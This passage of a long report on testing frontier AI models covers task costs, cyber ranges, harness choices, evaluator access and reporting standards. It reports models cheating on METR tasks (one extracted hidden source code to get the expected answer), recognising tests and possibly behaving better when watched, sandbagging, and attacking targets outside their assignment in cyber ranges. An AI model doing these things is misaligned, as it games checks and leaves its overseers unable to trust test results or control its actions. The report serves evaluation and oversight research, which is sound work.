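or 24 working weeks. At an assumed rate of $100 an hour, that comes to $96,000, before the cost of writing the tasks, checking them or running a model. The sum also assumes that everybody succeeds. METR counts only successful times, so if half the people worked the full 32 hours and failed, the evaluator would need about 1,920 hours to collect the same number of usable results.

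The next table keeps the ten tasks and three people and changes only the length.

| Length of each task | Expert hours | Cost at $100 an hour | One attempt, in eight-hour days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 240 | $24,000 | 1 |
| 16 hours | 480 | $48,000 | 2 |
| 32 hours | 960 | $96,000 | 4 |
| 64 hours | 1,920 | $192,000 | 8 |
| 128 hours | 3,840 | $384,000 | 16 |

Each step down the table extends the test's life by one doubling time, which is about four months at recent rates. Moving from 32-hour to 64-hour tasks adds $96,000 to the cost, or $24,000 for each extra month. Moving from 64 to 128 hours adds $192,000, or $48,000 for each extra month. A large developer could easily afford this, but a nonprofit with a few dozen staff might struggle to. Recruiting specialists to serve as baselines may be harder than raising the money, because people who are good enough usually have jobs, and few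 employers will release them for the 16 working days a 128-hour task takes.

The evaluator can also spend the same 960 hours on 30 tasks with one person each, instead of 10 tasks with three people each. Each task's time would be less certain, though the errors would largely cancel across the suite. ErnestScribbler's analysis of METR's data implies that people's times on a task typically differ by a factor of about 2.3, and averaging three people narrows the uncertainty for one task to a factor of about 1.6 (2.3 raised to the power 1/√3). The evaluator would learn much more about the model from 30 tasks than from 10. However, a task has no baseline if its only tester gives up.

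Some evaluators avoid the expense by comparing a new model with an old one. A developer checks whether the new model scores below one it has already judged safe, which the Frontier Model Forum calls a relative capability assessment. This takes no expert hours and works well for models that are less capable than the leading ones. It can't show whether a model that outscores all earlier models is safe, and evaluators need new tests most for those models.

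### Longer tasks and simulated networks

The most direct way to raise a test's ceiling is to lengthen the tasks. Long tasks measure whether a model can keep working towards a goal, notice its own mistakes and recover from them. They also cost more and reduce variety, because a budget that covers 120 eight-hour attempts covers only 30 attempts of 32 hours. Evaluators also wait longer for results. On Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra's median successful run lasted 42.6 hours, according to Help Net Security.

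A simulated environment combines many connected steps into one long task. AISI began with a simpler design, adapting public capture-the-flag challenges in which the model has to find a hidden piece of text. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that AISI changed its approach because these challenges were unrealistic, limited in complexity and poor at representing a defender's monitoring. Models were also getting better at them. No model could complete AISI's expert-level challenges before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them.

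AISI's ranges are networks of machines, services and weaknesses that experts arrange into a chain of attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a range called The Last Ones. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that it would take people 20 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to finish the attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version finished it in 6 of 10.

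Ten attempts are too few to tell those two versions apart. If both were equally good, a difference at least that large would occur by chance more than a third of the time. But the later version was also the first model to finish AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The earlier version had failed there, but it got stuck in the ordinary computer network, so the test didn't measure its ability to attack the industrial equipment.

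Counting steps gives the evaluator some warning before any model finishes. An average of 16 out of 32 steps shows progress that a pass-or-fail score would hide. Because the steps form a chain, models can also move quickly from partial progress to finishing. Suppose a model has the same chance of passing each step and one failure ends the attempt. It must pass each step 96.3% of the time to finish all 32 in 30% of attempts, and 98.4% of the time to finish in 60%. An improvement of about two percentage points per step therefore doubles the completion rate. Real steps vary in difficulty, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they help explain why a long range can go from unsolved to routinely solved within a few releases. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly complete The Last Ones.

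This design covers few scenarios, so AISI treats its range results as weaker evidence than its results on short tasks. When a model fails, AISI can't always tell whether the model lacked a hacking skill or lost track of a long plan. These early ranges also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success on them showed only that a model could attack a small, weakly protected network after someone had given it access.

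AISI gave Zero Energy stronger defences and did not plant a route to the goal. The range has three separately administered groups of Windows machines, and the model has to take over the research group. Diario TI reports that the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design and found no complete path to the goal. Leaving out the route made the range more realistic than an ordinary one in one respect, since real companies don't plant a way in for attackers. But without a known solution, AISI could no longer measure difficulty by timing people on it. Its guess that the range would last beyond 2026 therefore had less evidence behind it than a forecast based on human times.

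There was no warning in the scores either. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every attempt, and both Astra models succeeded in every run they completed. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur says that AISI will strengthen the network's isolation in the next version and test models starting both outside and inside the network. This would let AISI measure a model's ability to get into the network separately from its ability to move around inside it, which the router fault made hard to tell apart. AISI should also learn more from this change than from adding machines.

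### Unsolved problems and contests against experts

Mathematicians have a supply of unsolved problems that are known to be hard because many able people have failed to solve them. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős set draws 68 problems from those associated with Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician famous for posing them. Unsolved problems test whether a model can produce new knowledge in a field. Their answers can't leak because they don't exist yet, and the test isn't capped at human performance.

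Unsolved problems, however, don't come with a known scale of difficulty. Nobody knows how long one would take a person, so it can't be placed on a time-horizon chart. Some have stayed open because they are very deep, and others because few people cared about them. With 68 problems, each solution adds about 1.5 percentage points to the score, whether it is a major theorem or a neat result that took an afternoon. A score of zero is also hard to interpret, because the model may be close to solving the easiest problem or nowhere near it. Checking a claimed proof can take specialists weeks, unless the model writes it in a formal language that software can verify. Occasionally, a problem on such a list turns out to have a forgotten solution in an old journal.

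This design also suits some subjects much better than others. Working on an unsolved problem in mathematics is harmless, but an evaluator could not responsibly ask a model to solve an open problem in weapons design. The evaluator would need a safe proxy that exercises the same skills. AISI uses such proxies where a direct test would be dangerous, and points out that someone then has to show that the proxy tracks the dangerous ability.

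In a contest, the model and a skilled person do the same job, and software or judges decide who did better. In OpenAI's GDPval test, for example, professionals compare a model's work with another professional's without knowing which is which. Contests suit work with no single right answer, such as writing a legal memo, because a judge who can't define a perfect memo can still pick the better of two. However, they are expensive to repeat, and judges may reward polish over accuracy.

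Contests also have a ceiling, set by the skill of the human opponents. On the Virology Capabilities Test, GPT-6.2 Astra scored almost three times as high as human experts. When the gap is that wide, beating the experts again does little to show whether the next model is better. The evaluator can then pit models against one another, as chess programmers have done since their programs surpassed every human player. These contests have no fixed ceiling because the opponents improve too, but the resulting ratings don't show how models compare with people. A cyber range with a live defender would be a contest of this kind. AISI has said it plans ranges with active monitoring and real-time response. If the defender is also an AI, the range could get harder without anyone rebuilding it.

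### Trials of people with and without AI

The designs above test what a model can do by itself, but some decisions depend on what a person can do with the model's help. A randomised trial measures this directly by assigning people at random to do the same job with or without AI.

In the summer of 2025, the nonprofit Active Site ran such a trial with 153 novices, who attempted laboratory tasks modelled on a virology procedure. They were split almost evenly between a group that could use AI models and a group that could use only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% (four people) completed the procedure, compared with 6.6% (five people) in the internet group. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. All of these differences could have been due to chance.

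The result is evidence against a large effect, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one. By a standard power calculation, a trial of this size had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if AI raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 22%. To have the same chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate, the organisers would have needed about 640 people. When hardly anyone finishes the task, a trial has to be very large or measure progress through the intermediate steps.

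The trial ended in August 2025, and its organisers published the results in February 2026. That same month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, with about six times the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 from the spring of 2025. Six months is quick for a study that recruits, trains and supervises people in a laboratory, but by then the results described an earlier generation of models. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, the trial was well over a year old. It is still good evidence about the models it used, but it isn't evidence that Astra is harmless.

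A trial stays useful for longer if evaluators use it to calibrate a faster test. AISI describes using studies with people to establish what level of ability ought to cause concern, then automated tests to check whether new models have reached it. Suppose a trial finds that people start to benefit once a model scores 50% on a particular set of laboratory questions. The evaluator can give that set to every new model within days and repeat the trial only when scores move far beyond the range it covered. A trial that finds no clear benefit, like the one in 2025, suggests that models at the mid-2025 level don't help novices enormously, but it doesn't show at what score they would.

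AISI tiers its testing in a similar way. It begins with automated tests that take a few days, or one to two weeks with checks and reporting. If they find something concerning, it adds another week or two of work by experts. It reserves trials with people and extensive red teaming, which can take several more weeks, for the most worrying cases. AISI warns that a quick test may miss a real concern, so the slower tests are never run.

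### Letting AI write and grade the tests

If models can do a week of skilled work, an evaluator might reasonably ask them to build the next test. They are already useful for clearly specified parts of the job. A model can write the software for a simulated network, produce 50 variants of a task from one example, or try to pass a draft test by cheating, so that the evaluator can close any loopholes it finds. It can also write problems too hard for it to solve, because hiding a flaw in a large program is easier than finding one that someone else has hidden.

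METR's researchers found none of the models' designs for new evaluations useful, which suggests that AI currently speeds up building tests more than planning them. Even so, if AI cut the five months that AISI spent on Zero Energy to three, the institute could start each successor two months later and base it on a more recent forecast. AI would not speed up human baselines, because a 32-hour task takes a person 32 hours however quickly it was written. Any flaw common to AI-written tasks would also affect the whole suite, whereas human authors tend to make different mistakes.

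Automating the grading can save more, particularly for open-ended answers that software cannot check with a simple rule. In AISI's method, experts write a rubric that lists what a good answer must contain, and a model grades each answer against it. AISI calibrates the grader on answers that experts have scored. This works as long as the grader's mistakes are unrelated to those of the model under test.

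The grader's errors and the tested model's errors may well be related. Models from the same developer share training data and methods, and even rival developers train on much of the same internet. If the tested model has learned something false, the grader may have learned it too and mark the wrong answer as correct. Suppose a model gives 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones. A grader that accepts every right answer and misses one wrong answer in ten, at random, will give a score of 64. If half of the wrong answers come from a falsehood the grader has also learned, it will accept all 20 of those and two of the others, and give a score of 82.

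Calibrating on an older model's answers might never reveal this, because the older model may have made cruder mistakes that the grader could easily spot. It is safer for experts to recheck a random sample of the newest model's accepted answers. In the example, 22 of the 82 accepted answers are wrong, so a random sample of 30 would include about eight wrong ones. Using a grader from a different developer helps with errors peculiar to one company's models, but not with mistakes that all companies' models learned from the same sources. Where a task allows it, evaluators can avoid the problem altogether by requiring an answer that software can verify, such as the hidden text in a capture-the-flag challenge.

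### Who invented the methods

People who favour outside testing often suppose that outsiders also lead in designing the tests. The record supports them in some areas. These widely used methods began outside the developers:

- METR introduced the time horizon, which other evaluators, including AISI, have since adopted.
- AISI built multi-step cyber ranges for testing AI. It borrowed the underlying ideas from security professionals, who had long trained on simulated networks and competed in capture-the-flag games.
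- AISI also wrote Inspect, free software for running evaluations, which it made for its own staff and for other testers.
- SecureBio and its academic partners wrote the Virology Capabilities Test.
- The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI created WMDP, a set of questions about knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The Frontier Model Forum listed it in 2025 among the tests that developers commonly use. The same pair made Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, as Scale AI recounts.

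Developers originated other methods that are just as common:

- OpenAI published HumanEval in 2021. It asks a model to write short programs and runs them to see whether they work, and many later coding tests grade answers the same way.
- Researchers at DeepMind and Anthropic showed in 2022 how to use language models to write tests for other language models.
- OpenAI created GDPval, the contest between models and professionals.

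Several important tests belong on neither list. Princeton researchers devised SWE-bench, and OpenAI then paid people to check its problems and released the result as SWE-bench Verified. François Chollet published the first ARC puzzles in 2019 while working at Google, and a nonprofit now runs their successors. Epoch AI built FrontierMath with money from OpenAI. In early 2024 OpenAI and RAND, a research institute, published studies within days of each other on whether AI helps people plan biological attacks, so neither can fairly claim to have led. Scale AI is hard to classify because it sells data and services to developers and also helps write tests for their models. It has also agreed to develop tests with the American government's institute.

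Outsiders have done the most to measure how long models can work unsupervised and how well they can attack a network. Developers led in automatic grading of code and in using models to write tests, where early access to strong models was an advantage. However, the public record probably overstates the outsiders' share of this work, because a developer may use a test for years without publishing it.

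Inventing a testing method is also different from keeping a test current. HumanEval's way of grading is still used, though the best models solved almost all of its problems years ago. METR was the first to propose the time horizon, but its own test still fell behind the best models for much of 2026. Evaluators in that position would benefit less from another original idea than from having enough task writers and baseline testers to finish the next version by the time models reach the limit of the current one.

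## Getting a trustworthy result from a model that can cheat or recognise a test

A harder test can still give a misleading score. Evaluators used to test most models as chatbots, by asking a question and grading the answer. A model that works as an agent may take hundreds of actions with real tools, and the software around it determines what it can do and remember. The model may find a fault in the scoring and get credit for work it hasn't done, or recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Longer tasks can make these problems worse, because they give the model more chances to find a fault and the evaluator more to read afterwards.

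### Choices that change the score

The harness can determine whether an ability shows up at all. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 did better on the company's cyber ranges when the harness used compaction, a way of preserving the important parts of a long run as the model's memory fills up. An evaluator whose harness lacked compaction would have underestimated the model.

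The computing budget has a similar effect. When AISI raised the token limit on its cyber ranges from 10 million to 100 million, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the higher limit. Such a score is a lower bound on what the model can do, and OpenAI recommends that evaluators describe it as one.

Evaluators also choose how many attempts to allow. Suppose a model succeeds in one attempt out of ten. In ten independent attempts, it has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If each attempt costs $500, a success costs $5,000 on average, which a criminal group might be willing to pay. But when the work has to be right every time, more repetitions make a failure more likely. A model that succeeds nine times out of ten has only a 35% chance of doing ten jobs without a failure.

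Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, computing budget or extra training. How much an evaluator should do depends on which users the test is meant to represent. A test of what a beginner could achieve needs less elicitation than a test of what a well-funded team could. Refusals complicate this, because a model that declines a task may still be able to do it. SecureBio's virology score for GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, leaves out the questions that the model refused.

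Finally, someone has to read the transcripts, the records of what the model did. If an evaluator checks 100 transcripts at random and finds no cheating, the true rate could still be about 3%, since a sample that size would miss cheating at that rate about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Starting with the successful runs on the longest tasks is better, because a few false successes there can change the result most. In METR's older suite, six runs of each of the 31 longest tasks gave at most 186 such transcripts to check per model.

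### Three ways to count cheating

In June 2026 METR ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on that older suite, Time Horizon 1.1, which has a ceiling of about 16 hours. METR (2026) defines cheating as getting a better result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same harness. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

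METR's estimate of the model's 50% time horizon depended on how it counted those runs. The table's last column gives the assumption that would make each counting rule accurate.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval | Accurate if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | the model could not have solved those tasks honestly |
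| Discard the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | the model cheats as often on tasks it can solve as on tasks it can't |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not stated | the model could have solved all those tasks honestly |

Different rules for scoring cheating can give very different results. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks, solving three honestly, cheating on five and failing two. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 60% if the evaluator discards the cheating runs. The most accurate figure depends on why the model cheated. If it cheated only when it was stuck, 30% is about right, but if it cheated because that was quicker, 80% may be closer.

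METR considered none of its three estimates robust. Two are far above the suite's ceiling. Discarding the cheating runs left no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, so the resulting interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. The 11.3-hour estimate is within the suite's range, but it depends on METR having caught the cheating, and its interval also extends well above the ceiling.

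The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Horizons are doubling every four months, so that gap represents about 18 months of progress. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks.

Counting cheating as failure makes sense for tracking progress, because it gives no credit for a trick. For a safety decision, the same rule is risky because it can make a capable model look weaker than it is. Getting around a test's restrictions is also a skill, and a worrying one in a model that works on real computer systems. An evaluator should therefore report the cheating rate separately, however it scores cheating.

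METR still had to assess the model's risk. It relied on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared, and concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. The judgement was reasonable, but an outside test is supposed to reduce the need for the developer's own numbers.

Cheating had affected METR's results before. OpenAI says GPT-5.4 appeared to have a horizon of about 13 hours until METR's staff reviewed its runs and cut the estimate to about six. Readers can allow for a factor of two, but not for a factor of 24. The best remedy is to fix the fault and run the task again. METR also believes the wording of its prompts and instructions can affect how often models cheat, so clearer instructions may help. An evaluator working just before a release may not have time to do either.

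### Two harnesses for one set of puzzles

GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3, 62.7% and 99.9%, came out on the same day, 3 September 2026. The test puts a model into unfamiliar games without instructions, so the model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. Its score therefore depends heavily on what it can remember from one move to the next.

ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test, describes the two set-ups in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the developer built for its own model. For Astra, this harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compacts the record when it gets long. ARC Prize also varied the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

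| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings as well as different harnesses. At maximum effort in both harnesses, the gap is 35.9 percentage points. Even with reasoning effort set to none, Astra did better in the Provider Adapter harness than it did at maximum effort in the Standard one, and the better results also cost less.

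The 62.7% is the right score for comparing Astra with other companies' models through the same simple interface. The 99.9% shows how well Astra can do with the memory features OpenAI designed for it, which is closer to what a customer would get. The higher score is more relevant to decisions about danger, because a malicious user would not choose the weaker set-up. It may also be fairer for comparing Astra with people, who remember why they made their last move.

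Comparing scores from different harnesses can exaggerate a model's improvement. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many accounts of the launch, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. But the 7.8% came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. The improvement on that harness is still very large, but the published comparison made it look much larger.

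OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown in July how much the harness mattered. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% when OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and compaction. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out each game afresh at every move. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters.

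### Measuring evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Researchers measure it mainly by asking the model, reading its written reasoning, or looking for signs in its internal activity. Each method measures something slightly different.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. Twelve models judged 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five questions per transcript, and the questions were chosen because they worked well for that model. Performance was measured by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition would give 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three commercial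 families scored highest in its family.

The study treats these scores as an upper bound on awareness, because a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to spot it unprompted. This assumes the models answer honestly, which the study didn't check. It also didn't measure whether models behave differently once they recognise a test.

Models also gave uncertain ratings to real conversations. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues had six models rate real coding conversations on a scale where 1 means a test. The average rating was 0.41 when a Claude model had written the replies and 0.60 when a Gemini model had. An evaluator who ignores this effect can mistake a difference in writing style for a difference in awareness of being tested.

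Reading a model's reasoning gives a lower bound on how often it recognises a test, because it may do so without mentioning it. Apollo Research tested a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra for deception and sabotage in six simulated settings. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model's reasoning expressed awareness of a test in 41.1% of samples at the second-highest effort setting and 50.6% at the highest. GPT-5.5's rate was 27.7% at the second-highest setting.

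These percentages depend heavily on the tasks and the version of the model. Apollo's results for GPT-5.5 also include 52% in a test for deliberate underperformance and, according to Forkast, 43% for an earlier version in another comparison. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate in that comparison was 16%, but Apollo declined to call this a clear improvement. The model might have been less aware of the test, or its awareness might have been harder to see.

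Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for that hidden awareness in six open-weight models. They found a pattern in each model's internal activity that separated test questions from ordinary chats, with an AUROC above 0.7 in the best-performing layer. Yet when the models answered 1,000 questions from an honesty test, at least 93.9% of each model's outputs showed no sign of awareness. Test questions differ from chats in style, so the pattern may partly reflect style. The models were also much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Even so, the study is a good reason not to assume a model hasn't noticed a test just because its output shows no sign of it.

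### What awareness does to a favourable result

A favourable result is weaker evidence if the model may have behaved well because it recognised the test. A simple calculation shows how much weaker. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and recognises a share a of the tests it takes. If evaluators see it misbehave at a rate m overall, its rate when unaware is

u = m / (1 − a)

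Suppose a model misbehaves only when it doesn't recognise a test, and evaluators observe misbehaviour in 1% of runs. If the model recognises half the tests, its rate of misbehaviour when unaware is 2%. If it recognises 95% of them, the rate is 20%. Astra's stated awareness, in about half of tests, would only double the estimate. Unstated awareness is a larger worry, because nobody knows how close the share of tests it recognises is to 100%.

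The calculation assumes the worst case for how awareness affects behaviour, but the evidence for that effect is mixed. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research reported that covert misbehaviour rose when researchers reduced models' awareness of being tested and fell when they increased it. But in Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, the overall link between stated awareness and fewer covert actions came from differences between the test settings. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites later research in which a model's saying it was in a test had little effect on what it did. It also cites evidence that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. A high awareness rate is therefore a reason to doubt a good result, but it doesn't show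 that the model was pretending.

Apollo has drawn a cautious conclusion at least twice. Ivanov notes that when Apollo tested Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026, it gave the model's awareness of being tested as one reason it could not properly assess alignment. On Astra, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, because the model was highly aware of being tested and testing lasted only three days.

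OpenAI tried to make its test harder to recognise by building it from real work. It took 54,218 past tasks from employees' use of its coding agent, kept the earlier conversation and had Astra write the next turn, while another model simulated the tools. When a third model was given pairs of real and simulated records and asked to pick the real one, it chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Monitoring software flagged serious misbehaviour by Astra in 34 tasks, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

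But Astra expressed awareness of a test in 9.6% of these tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol in 2.8%, so Astra might have looked better only because it suspected a test more often. OpenAI therefore excluded every task in which either model voiced suspicion, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. Other evaluators could copy this useful check, though it can't exclude tasks in which a model recognised the test without saying so.

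Awareness can also make a bad result hard to interpret. In AISI's simulated cybersecurity tests, Astra sometimes attacked targets outside its assignment, and it often considered in its reasoning whether the environment was fake. If it attacks only when it correctly believes that nothing is real, the result is weaker evidence of danger. But a model willing to attack whatever it believes is fake will be dangerous whenever it is mistaken. AISI points out that other developers' models have wrongly called parts of a real environment simulated before doing things they shouldn't have.

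A falling rate of visible misbehaviour may mean that models have improved, or that they have learned to avoid detection. METR was partly reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was so obvious, because this suggested that OpenAI would also have caught something worse. If future models misbehave much less in tests, METR wants to know which explanation is right, and evaluators would need deep access to a developer's internal systems to find out.

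### OpenAI's advice to outside evaluators

In its playbook, published on 29 May 2026, OpenAI asks evaluators to start by stating what they are trying to show, because that determines the right set-up.

| Claim | Set-up that OpenAI recommends |
|---|---|
| A model can do a certain kind of task | The strongest harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably use |
| One model does better than another | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with a shared harness or a fixed set of harnesses chosen beforehand |
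| Safeguards can withstand an attack | The strongest credible attack for the kind of attacker in question, within a stated budget |

OpenAI then lists five hazards that evaluators should always check for: cheating, refusals, contamination, faulty tasks and sandbagging. Contamination means the model has seen the answers in training or can look them up. Sandbagging means deliberate underperformance. OpenAI also asks evaluators to test its models at least once through Codex, its own coding agent, as a minimum standard for eliciting their capabilities.

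Much of this advice goes against OpenAI's short-term interest, because stronger elicitation can only make a model look more dangerous, and a more dangerous model needs more expensive safeguards. An evaluator looking for dangerous abilities should therefore welcome the help, especially as nobody knows the model's settings better than the company that made it.

Comparisons between companies are different because a higher score helps sell the product. In July OpenAI advised people who compare models to rely on tests that use the same settings as ChatGPT and Codex. That suits a customer who plans to use those products, but an evaluator comparing companies needs conditions that favour none of them. The playbook suggests the open-source version of Codex as a possible shared harness. OpenAI trains its models to work with the memory features that Codex uses, so a rival's model might do worse in it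 for reasons that have little to do with ability. The playbook's other option, a fixed set of harnesses, is fairer. ARC Prize goes further and will publish both its neutral result and the result with each developer's own features.

Interests may also differ over the size of the attacker's budget that a test assumes. OpenAI warns that too small a budget can hide a weakness and too large a budget can exaggerate one. Both are true, but a developer about to release a product has a reason to assume a smaller one. An evaluator can avoid arguing over a single figure by publishing results at several budgets, so readers can see how much money it takes to break the safeguards.

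The playbook also leaves open how outsiders should test whether a model is inclined to misbehave, which is the kind of test that evaluation awareness undermines most. An evaluator who followed all of OpenAI's advice would get a more reliable capability score but still wouldn't know how to interpret a low rate of deception.

### What a report must state

The published details are often thin. Conrad Stosz, who chairs an industry group called the AI Evaluator Forum, described transparency as "quite poor overall right now", according to KPBS. For a reader to judge a score, the report should state:

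- the claim that the test is meant to support, and enough about the tasks to show which skills they require;
- the exact version of the model, its reasoning setting, its tools and harness, and which safeguards were on;
- the limits on tokens, time and attempts, the cost, and whether the score was still rising at the limit;
- how the evaluator elicited the model's best performance, and which kind of user or attacker that represents;
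- how many runs involved cheating, refusals or faulty tasks, how the evaluator counted them, and what the score would be under another rule;
- how many transcripts people or software checked, and how they chose them;
- how often the model appeared to recognise the test, how the evaluator measured this, and whether the result changes without those runs;
- how long the evaluator had, any conflicts of interest, and what the developer could review or remove.

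Most of these items follow OpenAI's own list, but the last one goes beyond it. Several evaluators have adopted a voluntary standard, AEF-1, which covers testing conditions and conflicts of interest. METR disclosed in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. It said this review changed none of its conclusions, but acknowledged that OpenAI had the legal right to block any that depended on confidential information.

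METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how an evaluator can be open about evidence it isn't allowed to publish. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can tell where they have to trust METR.

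## Getting access early enough and deep enough

Outside evaluators can invent new tests only as fast as developers let them see new models. An evaluator that first sees a model a week before release has time to run its existing tests, but not to find out what is new about the model and write a test for it.

### Days or weeks

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which tells developers how they can comply with the EU's AI law, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Developers have often given evaluators far less. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They found no sign that any developer had ever given more than 20 days.

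Those two models came out in 2025, and evaluators' access has been uneven since then. Apollo Research's deception tests of GPT-6 Astra lasted three days. SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra took 15 weekdays from first access to final report, with preliminary findings delivered on the fifth.

According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new methods, adapt old ones, build a suitable harness or rerun failed tests. They find little beyond the obvious weaknesses. Four weeks would be enough for AISI's automated tests and the expert follow-up, but not for its trials with people. Access windows this short don't leave time to build a major new test. AISI spent five months on Zero Energy, so an evaluator who wants a new test ready before release needs either a good forecast or access that continues between releases.

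Longer windows also have drawbacks. The developer has to assign staff to support the evaluators and may have to delay the product. The model may change so much in four weeks that the evaluators test a version the public will never use.

### What each level of access can reveal

An evaluation can miss a dangerous ability (a false negative) or overstate the danger (a false positive). Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, AL1 to AL3, each of which includes the ones below it. The last column lists the main errors that each level helps prevent.

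| Level | What the evaluator can do | What the developer discloses | Errors it helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Query the model and read its answers and raw reasoning; use versions without safety training; switch off classifiers; try checkpoints, which are versions saved during training | Broad topics in the training data; the product's standing instructions and tools; how the safeguards work and perform; whether internal tests gave conflicting results | Mistaking a refusal for inability |
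| AL2, "grey-box" | Fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the evaluator's own data; see the probability it gives to each word; see how classifiers respond | Detailed methods of the developer's own tests; settings used in the product | Missing an ability that prompts alone don't bring out; mistaking luck for ability |
| AL3, "white-box" | Read and alter the model's internal activity; inspect the classifiers directly | Full internal test reports; a detailed breakdown of the training data | Missing deliberate underperformance or behaviour that none of the test prompts triggers |

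The probabilities in AL2 remove some of the luck from a score. Suppose a model has an even chance of getting each of 200 multiple-choice questions right. An evaluator who asks each question once could easily record any score from 43% to 57%, but one who can read the probability the model gives to each answer will get 50% in a single pass. The time this saves matters most when the access window is short, but the method doesn't work for a long task in which the model takes hundreds of actions.

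Extra time and information mainly help evaluators catch false positives. An evaluator can rerun a test that gave a surprising result, or learn that the product won't include a tool that the test supplied.

The proposal sets at least 20 business days for AL1 and AL2, and more for AL3. The tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 were too short to meet even the lowest level, regardless of how much the evaluators could see. Deeper access can partly make up for a shorter testing period, since seeing the probabilities reduces the number of runs needed, but an evaluator with three days can't make much use of permission to fine-tune the model.

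Charnock and colleagues think developers can clearly provide AL2 access, because it is unlikely to pose significant security risks and existing technical and legal safeguards can probably handle any that remain. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a proprietary model. They based the access levels on public records and conversations with experts, so developers may have given more access in private than the paper shows.

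### Apollo Research's case for seeing inside the model

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, argues that reading a model's answers and reasoning is no longer enough to test for deception, because a model may recognise a test without saying so. When Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview, it found unspoken signs of such recognition at a rate of 6.5%. The model put its recognition into words at a rate of 0.8%, and an evaluator reading the text would have seen only those cases.

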